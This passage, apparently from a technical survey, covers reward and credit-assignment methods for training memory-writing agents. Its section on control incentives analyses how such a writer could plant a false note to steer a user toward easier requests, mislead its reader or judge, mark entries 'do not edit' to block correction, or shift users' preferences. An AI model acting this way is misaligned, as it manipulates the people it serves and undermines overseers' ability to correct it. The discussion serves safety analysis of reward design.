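| Predicted success with B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Predicted success with both | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Both entries help in the first account, and both do harm in the second. A million more episodes with one entry each would fit both accounts equally well, but a few dozen episodes with both entries would probably show which account is right.

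The general argument doesn't need the effects to add up. Take any function $v$ that fits the log, and replace it with

$$v_s(S) = v(S) + s\,(|S| - k)$$

where $k$ is the fixed number of retrieved entries and $s$ is a small number. Every episode in the log has $|S| = k$, so the extra term is always zero and the predictions stay the same. But the Shapley value of every entry has changed by $s$.

In this example, the log does show that A is worth 0.2 more than B. That difference may be enough for a system that always retrieves five entries, because deleting one entry only makes room for another. The missing information matters when deciding whether to show the reader an entry at all.

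Behnam points out that the theorem also covers training whenever a method learns a value for each entry from rollout rewards. The theorem doesn't rule out the methods in the earlier sections, which compare whole banks and don't need a value for each entry.

### What LEDGER does about it

Behnam's method, LEDGER, first tests which entries' values can be determined from the log. The test needs no outcomes, because it uses only counts of how often the retriever returned each entry and each pair of entries together. LEDGER then estimates the values that can be determined, with confidence intervals, and reports the rest as "undetermined". Ordinary regression software would return a number for every entry without any warning.

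The test found no entry with a determined value in any of 55 configurations of fourteen benchmarks, including LoCoMo and LongMemEval. One reason is that the number of entries retrieved is fixed. Another is that many benchmarks give each question its own set of entries, and asking a question once can determine the value of at most one entry in its set.

LEDGER also merges entries that the retriever always returned together, because the log can determine at most their combined value. For future episodes, it varies how many entries the retriever returns (three, five or eight in the experiments) and gives about 40% of the places to the least-retrieved of the 20 most similar entries. Varying the number alone does almost nothing, because the top three entries for a question are always among its top five.

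On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require combining several facts, this raised the share of entries with a determined value from 0.1% to 79.7% and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. On LoCoMo, accuracy rose by 2.7 points, probably because ordinary retrieval finds only a quarter of the needed evidence there, so replacing some of its choices does little harm.

The HotpotQA log consisted of 300 questions asked 24 times each, and few users would repeat questions that often. A determined value can still be misleading. The retriever chooses entries according to the question, so unless the log breaks that link, LEDGER's estimates have the same problem with easy questions as a plain average. On real data, LEDGER also assumes that the effects of entries are additive, which is false for duplicates.

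### MemCalib: finding the sentences that an entry influenced

Credit can also go to parts of the answer. *MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains reader models to give each remembered fact the right amount of influence. Some facts should have no effect on the answer, some should support a detail, and others should decide a main point. A judge model assesses how much influence each fact actually had.

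To find where a fact left its mark, the method removes it from the prompt and rescores the answer that the model has already written. For each token $y_t$ of the answer, it computes

$$\log p(y_t \mid \text{all facts}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{some facts removed})$$

A positive difference means the removed facts made the token more likely. The method removes all facts with the same kind of error (or correct use) together, and concentrates the reward or penalty on the tokens those facts influenced.

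Cao and colleagues also tried a coarser version that gives every token in a sentence the same weight. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it gave every fact the right influence in 65.7% of test answers, compared with 67.9% for the token-level version. Whole sentences therefore work nearly as well, and a person can check them. An annotator labelled the sentences in 160 sampled cases by their connection to the facts in question:

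| Sentence label | Share of the answer's tokens | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Partly relevant | 17.4% | 13.3% |
| Key | 34.6% | 61.9% |

Relevant sentences get nearly twice the credit an even split would give them, but a quarter of the credit still goes to irrelevant ones. The team reports that at least one of the three sentences with the most credit was relevant in 97% to 99% of cases, but if half of an answer's sentences are relevant, three picked at random would include a relevant one almost 90% of the time.

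Rescoring shows which words depended on a fact, but not whether a newly generated answer would have been right without it, which is what the memory writer's reward should depend on. Like leave-one-out, rescoring also gives duplicate entries too little credit, because removing one of two copies would barely change the probabilities.

### What each method costs

The table gives the number of times the reader must answer one question, divided by the number of entries retrieved for it.

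| Method | Runs per entry, 5 retrieved | Runs per entry, 10 retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Shapley value, all subsets | 6.4 | 102 |
| Shapley value, 16 random orders | up to 13.2 | up to 14.6 |
| Conditional credit, one set of other entries | up to 2 | up to 2 |
| LEDGER | 0, but needs a long and varied log | 0, but needs a long and varied log |
| MemCalib | 0, but one rescoring per group of removed facts | 0, but one rescoring per group of removed facts |

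With five entries there are only 32 subsets, so testing them all takes fewer runs than sampling 16 random orders, unless the software reuses results for subsets it has already run. With ten entries, sampling is the only practical way to estimate Shapley values. Sixteen orders is still a small sample, since MeClear's worst-case bound would require about 1,060 to estimate five values to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. In practice, though, the share of false entries MeClear found rose from 68% with four orders to 86% with sixteen.

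MemTrial needs only eight drafts for four notes because it tests a balanced half of the sixteen subsets. It estimates the Banzhaf value, which resembles the Shapley value but weights all subsets of the other notes equally. On one of its benchmarks, the notes made a detectable difference in only 2 to 4 of 56 months, about as often as chance would produce, so the method pools its estimates over many dates. *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) saves runs by testing only some subsets of the rules in an agent's memory. It counts every untested subset as a failure, which can distort the values when many subsets are missing.

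In training, sixteen rollouts of a LoCoMo conversation with 150 questions require 2,400 answers, and computing exact Shapley values for five entries per question would raise that to 76,800. A compromise that needs less computation is to group the entries that state the same fact and apply leave-one-out to whole groups. This takes about one run per group and fixes the simplest case in which leave-one-out misses an entry's contribution, where another entry states the same fact.

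### From the entry to the write that made it

Training rewards individual writes, but several writes can produce one entry, so the entry's credit can't always be assigned to a single write. Suppose the writer recorded a dog named Buddy in session 1 and updated the entry to two dogs in session 5. If removing the entry in session 20 makes the answer wrong, the entry gets full credit, but the test doesn't show how to divide that credit between the two writes. Restoring the session 1 version instead would show what the update added.

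Deletions and decisions to write nothing can't be tested by removing an entry, because they leave none to remove. For a deletion, the trainer can put the old entry back into the final memory bank and ask the question again. If the answer improves, the deletion did harm. This test takes one run, but it ignores everything the writer did differently afterwards because the entry was gone.

Measuring a memory entry's full contribution requires rerunning the agent from the moment the entry was written. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes such reruns for the steps of an agent that failed at a task. The software restores the exact state before a step, has the model choose again, and lets the agent continue to the end several times. It then compares how often these runs fail. Asking a language model to name the faulty step instead is unreliable; the best accuracy on one benchmark was about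 14%.

For a memory write, the same approach would need:

- a copy of the bank and of the writer's full input from just before the write;
- an alternative, such as leaving the bank unchanged or sampling a new write;
- the later sessions, with the writer processing them again from the changed bank;
- the same retriever, reader and questions at the end;
- several repeats of each version, since the models' outputs vary.

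Shah warns that models hosted by a provider can give different outputs even on their most deterministic setting. A local model can repeat a run exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed. Tools that act on the outside world need simulated versions so that a rerun doesn't repeat their effects, such as sending the same email again.

Rerunning from an early step also resamples every later step, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step from which rerunning still changes the result. In the rollout from the first section, the writer correctly recorded two dogs in session 5 but deleted the entry in session 12. Rerunning from session 5 would often fix the answer, because the writer might not repeat the deletion. Rerunning from session 12 would also fix it, but rerunning from session 13 would not, so the rule correctly blames session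 12. Rewards based on where the evidence lies miss this deletion, as do Memory-R2's local reruns, which stop at the end of each session.

This accuracy requires a lot of computation. Testing one write in session 5 of a 20-session conversation, with eight repeats of each version, means processing about 240 further sessions. That is too much for every write in a training run but practical for a sample of failures, where it can show whether the less compute-intensive credit method attributes those failures to the right writes.

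## Working out how far ahead a memory writer is paid to plan

Rerunning a conversation can show that a write in session 5 changed an answer in session 20, but training may not reward the writer for that change, because many schemes compute the reward long before session 20. Whether training rewards it depends on the planning horizon, which the discount factor alone doesn't determine.

### Reading the horizon off a training scheme

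A designer can usually work it out from four questions:

1. When does the scored event happen? Find the answer or task result that produces the reward, and count the sessions that pass between the write and that event.
2. How much do later rewards shrink? Find the discount factor and the unit it applies to, which may be a turn, a session or a whole attempt at a task. Value transport and similar methods carry reward back without this shrinkage, so check for those too.
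3. Where does the optimization window end? Trainers often cut a long history into pieces. Events after a write's own piece can't affect its reward, even if the bank carries over.
4. Can the write change the later sessions? It can't if they come from a recording. It can if an agent acts on the bank and a user or an environment responds.

The event, the discount and the window together determine how far ahead a memory writer is rewarded for planning. Whether later sessions can change determines what the writer could do within that distance to raise its reward.

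Suppose the bank has room for one more note. Note A would add 1 point to the next session, and note B would add 3 points ten sessions from now. With a discount factor $\gamma$ per session, training favours note B only if

$$3\gamma^{10} > \gamma, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma > (1/3)^{1/9} \approx 0.885$$

| Discount factor per session | Value of note A | Value of note B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
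| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.71 |

The threshold depends on the unit of time used for discounting. If the trainer discounts once per turn and a session has twenty turns, the two benefits are 180 turns apart and the threshold for favouring note B rises to about 0.994, so even a factor of 0.99 would favour note A. If the window ends after five sessions, note B receives no reward at any discount factor.

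In practice the discount factor is often 1. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes this as the typical choice when an automatic check supplies one reward at the end of each episode. Later rewards then count in full toward a write, however long the delay, and the planning horizon extends to the end of the window.

### The horizon in published schemes

The table applies the first three questions to the main schemes from earlier sections. All of them train on recorded material.

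| Scheme | When the reader answers | Discount | Longest gap that affects the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-R1 | Right after the write, on questions linked to the current turn | None | Almost none |
| Memory-R2, local reruns | At the end of the session | None | The rest of the session |
| Hy-Memory | After the last chunk of the window | 0 | Four more chunks, or about 40 turns |
| *Mem-α* | After the last chunk of the input | None | The rest of an input of up to 30,000 tokens |
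| Zhang and colleagues | After the last chunk of the input | None | The rest of the input |
| Memory-R2, global branch | After the final session | None | 31 sessions |

The $\gamma$ in Mem-α's reward formula is a weight on content validity, not a discount factor.

Hy-Memory shows why the timing of the scored event matters as much as the discount. Although the discount factor is 0, training rewards the writes in a chunk for more than their immediate effect, because Fei and colleagues have the writer finish every chunk in the window before the reader answers anything. A fact from chunk 1 must therefore still be in memory after the writer has processed chunks 2 to 5. The zero discount keeps chunk 5's own probe score out of chunk 1's reward, but it doesn't move the test of chunk 1 any earlier. The horizon ends with the window, since no credit passes between windows.

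In Memory-R2's global branch, a write in session 3 of a 32-session conversation gets its reward 29 sessions later. The curriculum that prevented the collapse in training also lengthens the planning horizon in stages. A write in session 3 is rewarded 5 sessions later in the first stage, 13 in the second and 29 in the third.

Two schemes with long horizons can reward different things. Apart from a penalty on the size of the final bank, the global branch rewards a session's writes based only on questions about that session, so a write in session 3 gets no credit for helping the writer take better notes in session 10. Mem-α rewards this preparation because every write shares the score for the whole final bank.

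A selection step outside the training run can also lengthen the horizon. If a team trains only on immediate scores but keeps whichever checkpoint does best after 32 sessions, it will favour writers whose memories help in later sessions, even though no single update rewards this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied a related effect in content recommendation, where an algorithm can raise its score by changing which users it serves or what they like. Adding meta-learning, an outer loop that adjusts how the system learns, could produce this behaviour. They built small "unit tests" for it, which both meta-learning and Q-learning sometimes failed. Choosing memory prompts by their multi-session scores can lengthen the horizon in the same way.

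### Recorded sessions, live sessions and control incentives

A long horizon means something quite different when the later sessions can change. Work on causal influence diagrams makes the difference precise. In such a diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, and some nodes represent an agent's decisions or its reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$. Let $U$ be the reward, $\mathrm{pa}^D$ what the agent observes when it decides, and $\pi^*$ an optimal policy. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some decision $d$ gives

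$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D]$$

Here $U_{X_d}$ is the reward the agent would get if $X$ took the value that decision $d$ would give it, while the agent's actual decision still had all its other effects. In other words, the agent's influence on $X$ affects its reward.

A diagram allows a control incentive on $X$ exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to $X$ and on to the reward. This graphical test shows where an incentive can exist, but not how strong it is. It covers one decision at a time, so for a memory writer we can treat one write as the decision and take the writer's later behaviour as given.

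With recorded sessions, the paths are:

- write → memory bank → reader's answer → reward
- write → memory bank → the writer's own later writes → final bank → reader's answer → reward
- recorded sessions → questions and reference answers → reward

No arrow leads from the write to the recorded sessions. A delay of thirty sessions gives the writer more of its own later writes to influence, but the only way to the reward still runs through the reader's answer. With live sessions, there is another path:

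- write → memory bank → what the agent does in a later session → how the user or environment responds → task result → reward

The user's behaviour now lies between the write and the reward, so the diagram allows a control incentive on it.

Suppose Andrew's assistant earns a point whenever a session ends with a completed request. In session 12, the memory writer could note that Scout gets carsick, which would help the agent plan a trip with the dogs. It could also falsely note that Andrew prefers to arrange travel himself. An agent that reads the false note may steer Andrew away from travel and towards easier requests, so that more sessions earn a point. With recorded sessions, the false note earns no extra points, because Andrew's request about the trip is already in the recording.

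Everitt and colleagues give a similar example of a recommender system that earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system can increase its reward by making users more predictable. They propose rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system then gains no reward from changing the user's opinions, although it still has an incentive to choose posts with many predicted clicks. Recorded sessions have much the same effect in memory training, because the user in them doesn't react to anything the writer does.

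This protection is limited because a control incentive concerns only influence that raises the reward, so its absence doesn't rule out influence as a side effect. A writer trained entirely on recordings can still produce entries that sway users after deployment. It can also game the reward without any live session, for instance by writing entries that mislead the reader or the judge. The reward can still favor influence over the writer's own later writes. Hy-Memory and Memory-R2's global branch both reward a fact's survival, so an entry marked "permanent, do not edit" might outscore a plain statement of the same fact, even though the label would also block a correction.

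Recorded sessions also have a drawback. *AMemGym* (2026), which presents an interactive environment for testing and improving memory in long conversations, argues against judging an assistant on conversations it didn't take part in. An assistant that remembers Scout asks different questions from one that has forgotten him, and gets different answers. A recording leaves out these effects, whether they help or hurt.

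### Two methods that train on live sessions

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, train an agent that gets up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt it writes a reflection, which stays in its context for the next one. Their method, LaMer, gives an action in attempt $n$ the return

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

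where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the return within the current attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole return of a later one, and $N$ is the number of attempts. With the default $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0.6$, a success on the second attempt counts for 0.6 towards actions in the first, and a success on the third counts for 0.36. The reflection itself earns the reward of the next attempt. A good reflection changes what the agent does there, and training pays for exactly that.

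The horizon is two further attempts, and the agent starts each from the same initial state. Even with this short horizon, training took about twice as long as with independent attempts, because each attempt depends on the one before and the software can't run them in parallel.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, train an agent on pairs of similar tasks. While working on the first task, the agent can save a piece of code, called a skill, for use in the second. Their method, SAGE, gives the first task its ordinary score, plus one extra point if both tasks succeed and the agent used a skill from the first task in the second. The bonus therefore reaches only one task ahead, although the benchmark, AppWorld, groups its tasks in threes. On its standard test set, the agent completed all three tasks in 60.7% of groups, compared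 with 51.8% for an agent trained by ordinary GRPO without a skill library. SAGE's agent also learned from an expert model's examples first, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the delayed bonus.

SAGE adds its bonus only when both tasks succeed, so an agent can't earn it by neglecting the first task to prepare for the second. LaMer's return can reward an agent for doing worse on the first attempt if that helps it do better later. This is desirable for puzzles, since a failed first attempt does little harm and the agent may learn a lot from it. It would be less desirable in an assistant that prepares tax returns, where the first attempt may be the one that gets filed.

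### The horizon a model shows in use

A trained model's planning horizon may be longer or shorter than the one its training rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove in *MONA* that an agent optimized only for its present step has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but they warn that this doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Language models trained to predict one token at a time, for example, still write coherent paragraphs. A memory writer may also keep a habit of planning from earlier training, or fail to learn a long horizon because the late reward is too noisy.

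A useful note doesn't prove that its writer planned ahead. Mem-α's notes worked even on inputs far longer than any in its training. A note about an allergy stays useful for as long as it is in the memory bank, however far ahead the model planned when writing it.

To measure the displayed horizon, a tester has to make the writer choose between information that is useful soon and information that is useful later. One way is to give the writer a session that contains two facts and room for only one entry. Andrew might mention that he will want help with Buddy's vet appointment next session, and with a kennel form for Scout ten sessions from now. Each fact helps with only one of these tasks. The tester then varies the delay before the kennel form, from two sessions to perhaps forty, and the number of questions that each fact will answer.

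For each delay $d$, the tester looks for the ratio $R$ at which the writer chooses the two facts equally often. If the nearer benefit comes after one session, the implied discount factor is

$$\hat\gamma = R^{-1/(d-1)}$$

If the kennel fact has to be worth twice as much at a delay of ten sessions, $\hat\gamma$ is about 0.93 per session. A ratio that stays near 1 at every delay would mean that the writer doesn't discount for delay. A sudden jump in the ratio after five sessions would suggest that the writer has learned where its training window ended.

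The tester should make several checks before trusting such a number. The test assumes that the writer can predict when each fact will matter, so the tester should check this separately. Swapping which fact helps first guards against a preference for vets over kennels. The tester should also run the test before memory training, because only the change in results can be due to that training. About 100 runs per combination of delay and ratio would place each choice rate within ten percentage points, so six delays and five ratios would need about 3,000 runs. Each run is a single write, so the test takes little compute compared with training.

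In a harder version of the test, the agent could spend part of the current task collecting information for a note, lowering its current score. A tester would then vary both how much the score drops and how long it takes for the note to become useful.

The published evaluations of Memory-R1, Memory-R2, Mem-α and Hy-Memory measure answers, which don't show this trade-off. Jiang and colleagues' results come closer to showing it. They compared LaMer, which uses the GiGPO optimizer, with GiGPO trained on independent attempts, and gave both the same number of attempts per update.

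| Task | First-attempt success, independent | First-attempt success, LaMer | Success within three attempts, independent | Success within three attempts, LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper, LaMer's agent does worse than the other agent at first and much better by the third attempt. If a success earns 1 point, its total discounted reward is higher at any discount factor above about 0.36 on MineSweeper and 0.33 on WebShop. Training used 0.6, so giving up some early success earned more reward overall. The first attempt didn't suffer in Sokoban, where the agent sees the whole board from the start and has little to discover.

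This is only indirect evidence of a displayed horizon, because the experiment compares two training methods and doesn't vary the delay for one trained model. The lower first-attempt score could also come from more varied play, without any planned sacrifice. Jiang and colleagues did train separate agents with different values of $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, and found that more foresight didn't always help. Values around 0.6 gave the best final results on Sokoban and WebShop, while about 0.9 worked better on MineSweeper.

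### Reasons to want a long horizon, and reasons to worry

A memory writer with a very short horizon misses much of the purpose of memory, which is to help later. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) argues that rewards spanning several episodes are particularly valuable for memory that outlasts a task, because the value of such memory emerges only with repeated use. For example, a user's allergy might matter in only one of forty sessions. Asking questions about old facts right after a write can provide some of that reward earlier, but only for uses the questions cover.

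A short horizon can also reward harmful notes. Suppose a coding agent records a shortcut that gets the next session's tests to pass but leaves the program hard to repair. Rewarding the writer only for the next session encourages it to keep that note, while also reducing its reward when the tenth session fails gives it a reason to leave the note out.

A longer horizon may also favour influencing people, because the rewards of that influence have more time to accumulate. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it changes his preferences and each later exposure scores +100. Over two steps the loss and the gain cancel out, and over any longer horizon the best policy is to keep exposing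 him. With no limit on the number of steps, and if doing nothing scores 0, continued exposure scores higher than doing nothing at any discount factor above 0.5. That is well below the 0.885 that training needed to favour the more valuable note in the earlier example. A discount factor high enough to favour good long-term notes may therefore also favour this kind of influence.

Shortening the horizon is only a partial answer. Carroll and colleagues find that, under weak conditions, a long enough horizon always creates incentives to influence users when the system optimizes their reactions as they occur. But a shorter horizon can create incentives for other kinds of influence. A writer rewarded only for Andrew's satisfaction in the next session could still gain by leaving the agent a note to flatter him.

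For a memory writer that mainly has to preserve facts, it is safer to start with long recorded histories, because the horizon can cover dozens of sessions without letting the writer raise its reward by influencing the user's behaviour. Training on live sessions makes more sense when the notes have to change what an agent does, as LaMer's reflections do. In that case, it seems wise to start with a horizon of one or two tasks and lengthen it only if later sessions improve for the user as well as in the score.

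## Scoring a write at once by recall, compression and faithfulness

A trainer can score each write as soon as the writer makes it, without running any later sessions. The score might measure how many of the session's facts reached the memory bank, or whether the session supports what a new entry claims. The reward then applies directly to that write. However, several published immediate scores still use the later question or its answer.

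Local scores come in five main kinds:

| Kind | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Hide parts of the session, have a frozen model fill them in from the writer's notes, and grade the result |
| Recall | List the facts worth keeping and compute the share that the new bank contains |
| Compression | 1 − (length of the notes ÷ length of the source text) |
| Faithfulness | Split an entry into claims and compute the share that the session or the old bank supports |
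| Agreement with a reference | Compare the new bank with one prepared in advance |

### Two entries for Buddy and Scout

These scores can rank two entries differently. Suppose the bank records that the user has a dog named Buddy and enjoys walking him. In session 5, the user mentions Scout in a 40-word passage. Entries A and B below could each replace the old entries.

| | A: "The user adopted a dog named Scout." | B: "The user has two dogs, Buddy and Scout, and enjoys walking them." |
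|---|---|---|
| Recall of three facts (has Buddy, enjoys walking Buddy, has Scout) | 1/3 = 0.33 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Compression | 1 − 7/40 = 0.83 | 1 − 12/40 = 0.70 |
| Faithfulness | 1/1 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Answer in session 20 | One | Two |

Entry B loses a quarter of its faithfulness score because the user never mentioned walking Scout. Entry A, the mistaken one, scores higher on both compression and faithfulness, while B leads only on recall. With equal weights, B has the higher total, 2.45 to 2.16, but A comes out ahead if recall has less than about 0.56 times the weight of each of the other two scores.

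Even recall helps only because the list includes facts already in the bank. If the list covered only the new passage, both entries would score 1 for recall, and A would have the higher total.

### SumOne: filling in hidden text from a summary

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, train a 2-billion-parameter model to summarize the older part of an agent's history during a task. Like MERLIN, it learns from the recorded material itself, without any task reward. One round of training goes like this:

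1. The model summarizes the old history.
2. The software divides that history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random.
3. A frozen 9-billion-parameter model fills in the hidden blocks, using the summary, the visible blocks and the context that the agent keeps.
4. A judge model gives each block a recall score $r_i$ (how much of the true content came back) and a precision score $p_i$ (how much of the reconstruction is true).

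The reward for summary $S$ is

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega}(r_i + p_i) - \lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of hidden blocks, $L_{\max}$ the maximum length of a summary and $\lambda$ the weight of the length penalty. Without the penalty, the model could do well by copying most of the history.

The team tested the summaries on DeepSearchQA (web research), SWE-bench Verified (software repair) and LongMemEval. CoMem, one of the systems they compared, learns from the behaviour of the agent that uses its summaries.

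| | Full history | Same small model, untrained | CoMem | SumOne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| LongMemEval | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

SumOne scored only 0.04 lower than the full history on each agent task while using about a quarter of the resources. It also beat CoMem on all three tests, but CoMem is a separately developed model, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

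The loss on LongMemEval was much larger, at 0.30. A likely reason is that an agent's task description stays in its context, so the summarizer has access to the agent's goal. An assistant's memory usually has to work without that information. CoMem scored 0.61 and SumOne 0.43 on LongMemEval's questions about changed facts, which are the closest to the dog example.

### TRUSTMEM: checking what each update did to the bank

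A local check can catch a mistaken deletion in the session where it happens, which the evidence-based rewards in Memory-R2 and Hy-Memory often fail to do. Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMEM*, give a frozen language model the new text, the writer's operations and the entries those operations touched. It checks three things:

- coverage: whether the important new information reached the bank;
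- preservation: whether valid old entries survived;
- faithfulness: whether the new text or the old bank supports each added or changed claim.

Preservation is the check that would penalize deleting Buddy. The verifier combines the three checks into a score between 0 and 1, which has a weight of 0.1 in the reward. The reward also includes the usual score for later answers, a compression term like *Mem-α*'s with a weight of 0.05, and two checks on the operations' format and content.

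The trainer also uses the verifier's scores to pick out the best-rated and worst-rated updates for the same text. If their scores differ by more than 0.15, it directly trains the writer to make the better one more likely. For this, the verifier only has to rank updates correctly, even if its exact scores are unreliable.

The full method averaged 66.3 on Mem-α's validation tasks. The average fell to 58.7 without the verifier's reward, and to 60.3 when training used the verifier's scores as numbers, without ranked pairs, so the ranking seems to provide much of the benefit. Removing the compression term lowered the average to 61.8, so a light penalty on length also helped.

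The trained writer omitted important information in 8.1% of its updates, 40% less often than the best competing system. This is encouraging but partly expected, since the judge that counted errors checked for much the same faults as the verifier. On HaluMem, the writer was best at extracting facts, but the system answered 55.2% of questions correctly, compared with 59.4% for a competitor, Mem-T.

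In the same comparison, a system called AtomMem had the highest accuracy in the table, with 87.5% of its extracted memories accurate, but it recovered only 0.28% of the facts it should have stored. Because an empty memory bank contains no false claims, a faithfulness score needs a recall score alongside it.

### DeltaMem: matching a reference change

*DeltaMem* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids hand-labelling memory operations by creating the labels before the conversations. A language model invents a user and 25 events in that user's life, then decides which memory entries each event should add or update and picks keywords for every entry. It then writes a dialogue containing those facts for each event. Repeating this for 300 invented users produced 7,500 dialogues with known target memory banks.

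For the reward, the trainer collects the entries in the writer's bank that are missing from the target, $\Delta_{\text{pred}}$, and those in the target that are missing from the writer's bank, $\Delta_{\text{target}}$. It pairs similar entries one to one. Each pair scores $s_{ij}$, the share of the target entry's keywords that appear in the writer's version. Then

$$P = \frac{\sum s_{ij}}{|\Delta_{\text{pred}}|}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum s_{ij}}{|\Delta_{\text{target}}|}, \qquad r_{\text{trans}} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

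This makes up 80% of the reward, and the rest checks format and whether the writer found the relevant old entries. The reward doesn't depend on any later questions.

Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 71.0 to 75.1 on LoCoMo and from 57.1 to 63.6 on PersonaMem. On HaluMem, its extraction score rose from 68.0 to 80.7 and its answer accuracy from 62.5 to 66.4. Answers improved less than extraction, which makes sense because the reward measures the memory bank directly. Zhang and colleagues report that Memory-R1, trained on answers, scored 62.3 on LoCoMo. But DeltaMem already scored well above that before training, so the comparison can't show which reward is better.

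The main weakness is that a reference bank records each fact in only one of the acceptable ways. Suppose the target updates Buddy's entry to "The user adopted two dogs, Buddy and Scout", with the keywords "two", "Buddy" and "Scout", and the similarity check accepts the best available pair.

| What the writer did | $P$ | $R$ | Reward | Answer in session 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated the entry exactly as in the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | Two |
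| Overwrote Buddy with "The user adopted a dog named Scout" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 | One |
| Kept Buddy's entry and added one for Scout | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.22 | Two |

The formula rewards the harmful overwrite more than the harmless extra entry, because only one of the two separate entries can match the merged target. Scoring against several acceptable reference banks and using the highest score would reduce this problem.

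### Rewards that arrive early but use the later answer

To test whether a score depends on later events, one can keep the session, the old memory bank and the write fixed, and change what happens or what someone asks afterwards. If the score changes, it uses information about the future, even if the trainer gives it as a reward immediately.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Look Back to Reason Forward*, train a model that reads a long document in chunks and can search its own earlier notes. After each chunk, the model earns

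$$r_t = \max_{y \in Y}\text{recall}(y, m_t) - \max_{y \in Y}\text{recall}(y, m_{t-1})$$

$m_t$ is the memory after chunk $t$, $Y$ is the set of accepted answers to the final question, and $\text{recall}(y, m)$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the memory. (The paper's formula reverses the two arguments, which doesn't match its definition of recall.) The model receives a reward at every step, but each reward depends on the final question.

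It also misses useful steps. In the dog example, the answer is "two", so adding a correct separate entry for Scout earns nothing because the entry doesn't contain that word. *InfoMem* (2026) likewise measures how much a memory supports the known answer. In its experiments, this reward had a stronger effect when given only to runs that ended in a correct answer.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One Memory*, train a separate model to score each step of an agent that searches a store of events, adds notes to a working memory, skips irrelevant results and decides when to stop. The scoring model sees the whole run, the correct answer and the passages that contain the evidence. Training then averages the scores within each type of action, averages across the types, and gives every step the same total:

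$$R(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(\tau)|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{A}(\tau)} g_c(\bar r_c)$$

where $\mathcal{A}(\tau)$ is the set of action types in run $\tau$, $\bar r_c$ the mean score for type $c$, and $g_c$ a rescaling to between 0 and 1. With ten perfect searches and one poor note scored 0.2, a plain average would be 0.93, while this formula gives 0.6. The agent therefore can't hide bad notes behind many easy searches. But the total isn't local in either sense, because it depends on the later answer and every step shares it. On LoCoMo, the method reached an F1 of 61.0, up from 55.8 before training.

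Some methods score a write by what the agent does next instead of by a correct answer. *CoACT* (2026) shortens a coding agent's tool output and rewards a shortened version if the agent's next action stays the same. *TRACER* (2026) describes a penalty assessed "immediately after each compression event", but the penalty counts the tool calls that the agent makes afterwards to recover lost information.

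### Belief entropy: rewarding clear notes

Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, try to measure how clear a memory is without using the correct answer. After every update, the model uses its memory to say how far the task has progressed and what information is still missing. The method computes the model's uncertainty about each next token of the reply, and averages it to get the "belief entropy" $H$. The reward at turn $k$ is

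$$R_k = \alpha\,\sigma(-H(m_k)) + r_{\text{final}}$$

where $r_{\text{final}}$ scores the final answer, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\alpha = 0.5$. Since $H$ can't be negative, the bonus for clarity is at most 0.25.

What the model is asked matters a great deal. The table gives average accuracy over eight document lengths.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 78.9 |
| Plus certainty when asked for the answer | 77.7 |
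| Plus certainty when asked what is missing | 80.4 |
| Plus certainty when asked about progress and what is missing | 81.2 |

Scoring a write by a direct answer from the memory did worse than using no local score. Liu and colleagues suggest that this rewards the model for becoming confident before it has enough evidence. Certainty about the answer correlated with accuracy (0.54 in absolute value) but was still not a good training target. In the dog example, a memory that wrongly records Scout as the user's only dog could also be rewarded, because it supports a very confident answer.

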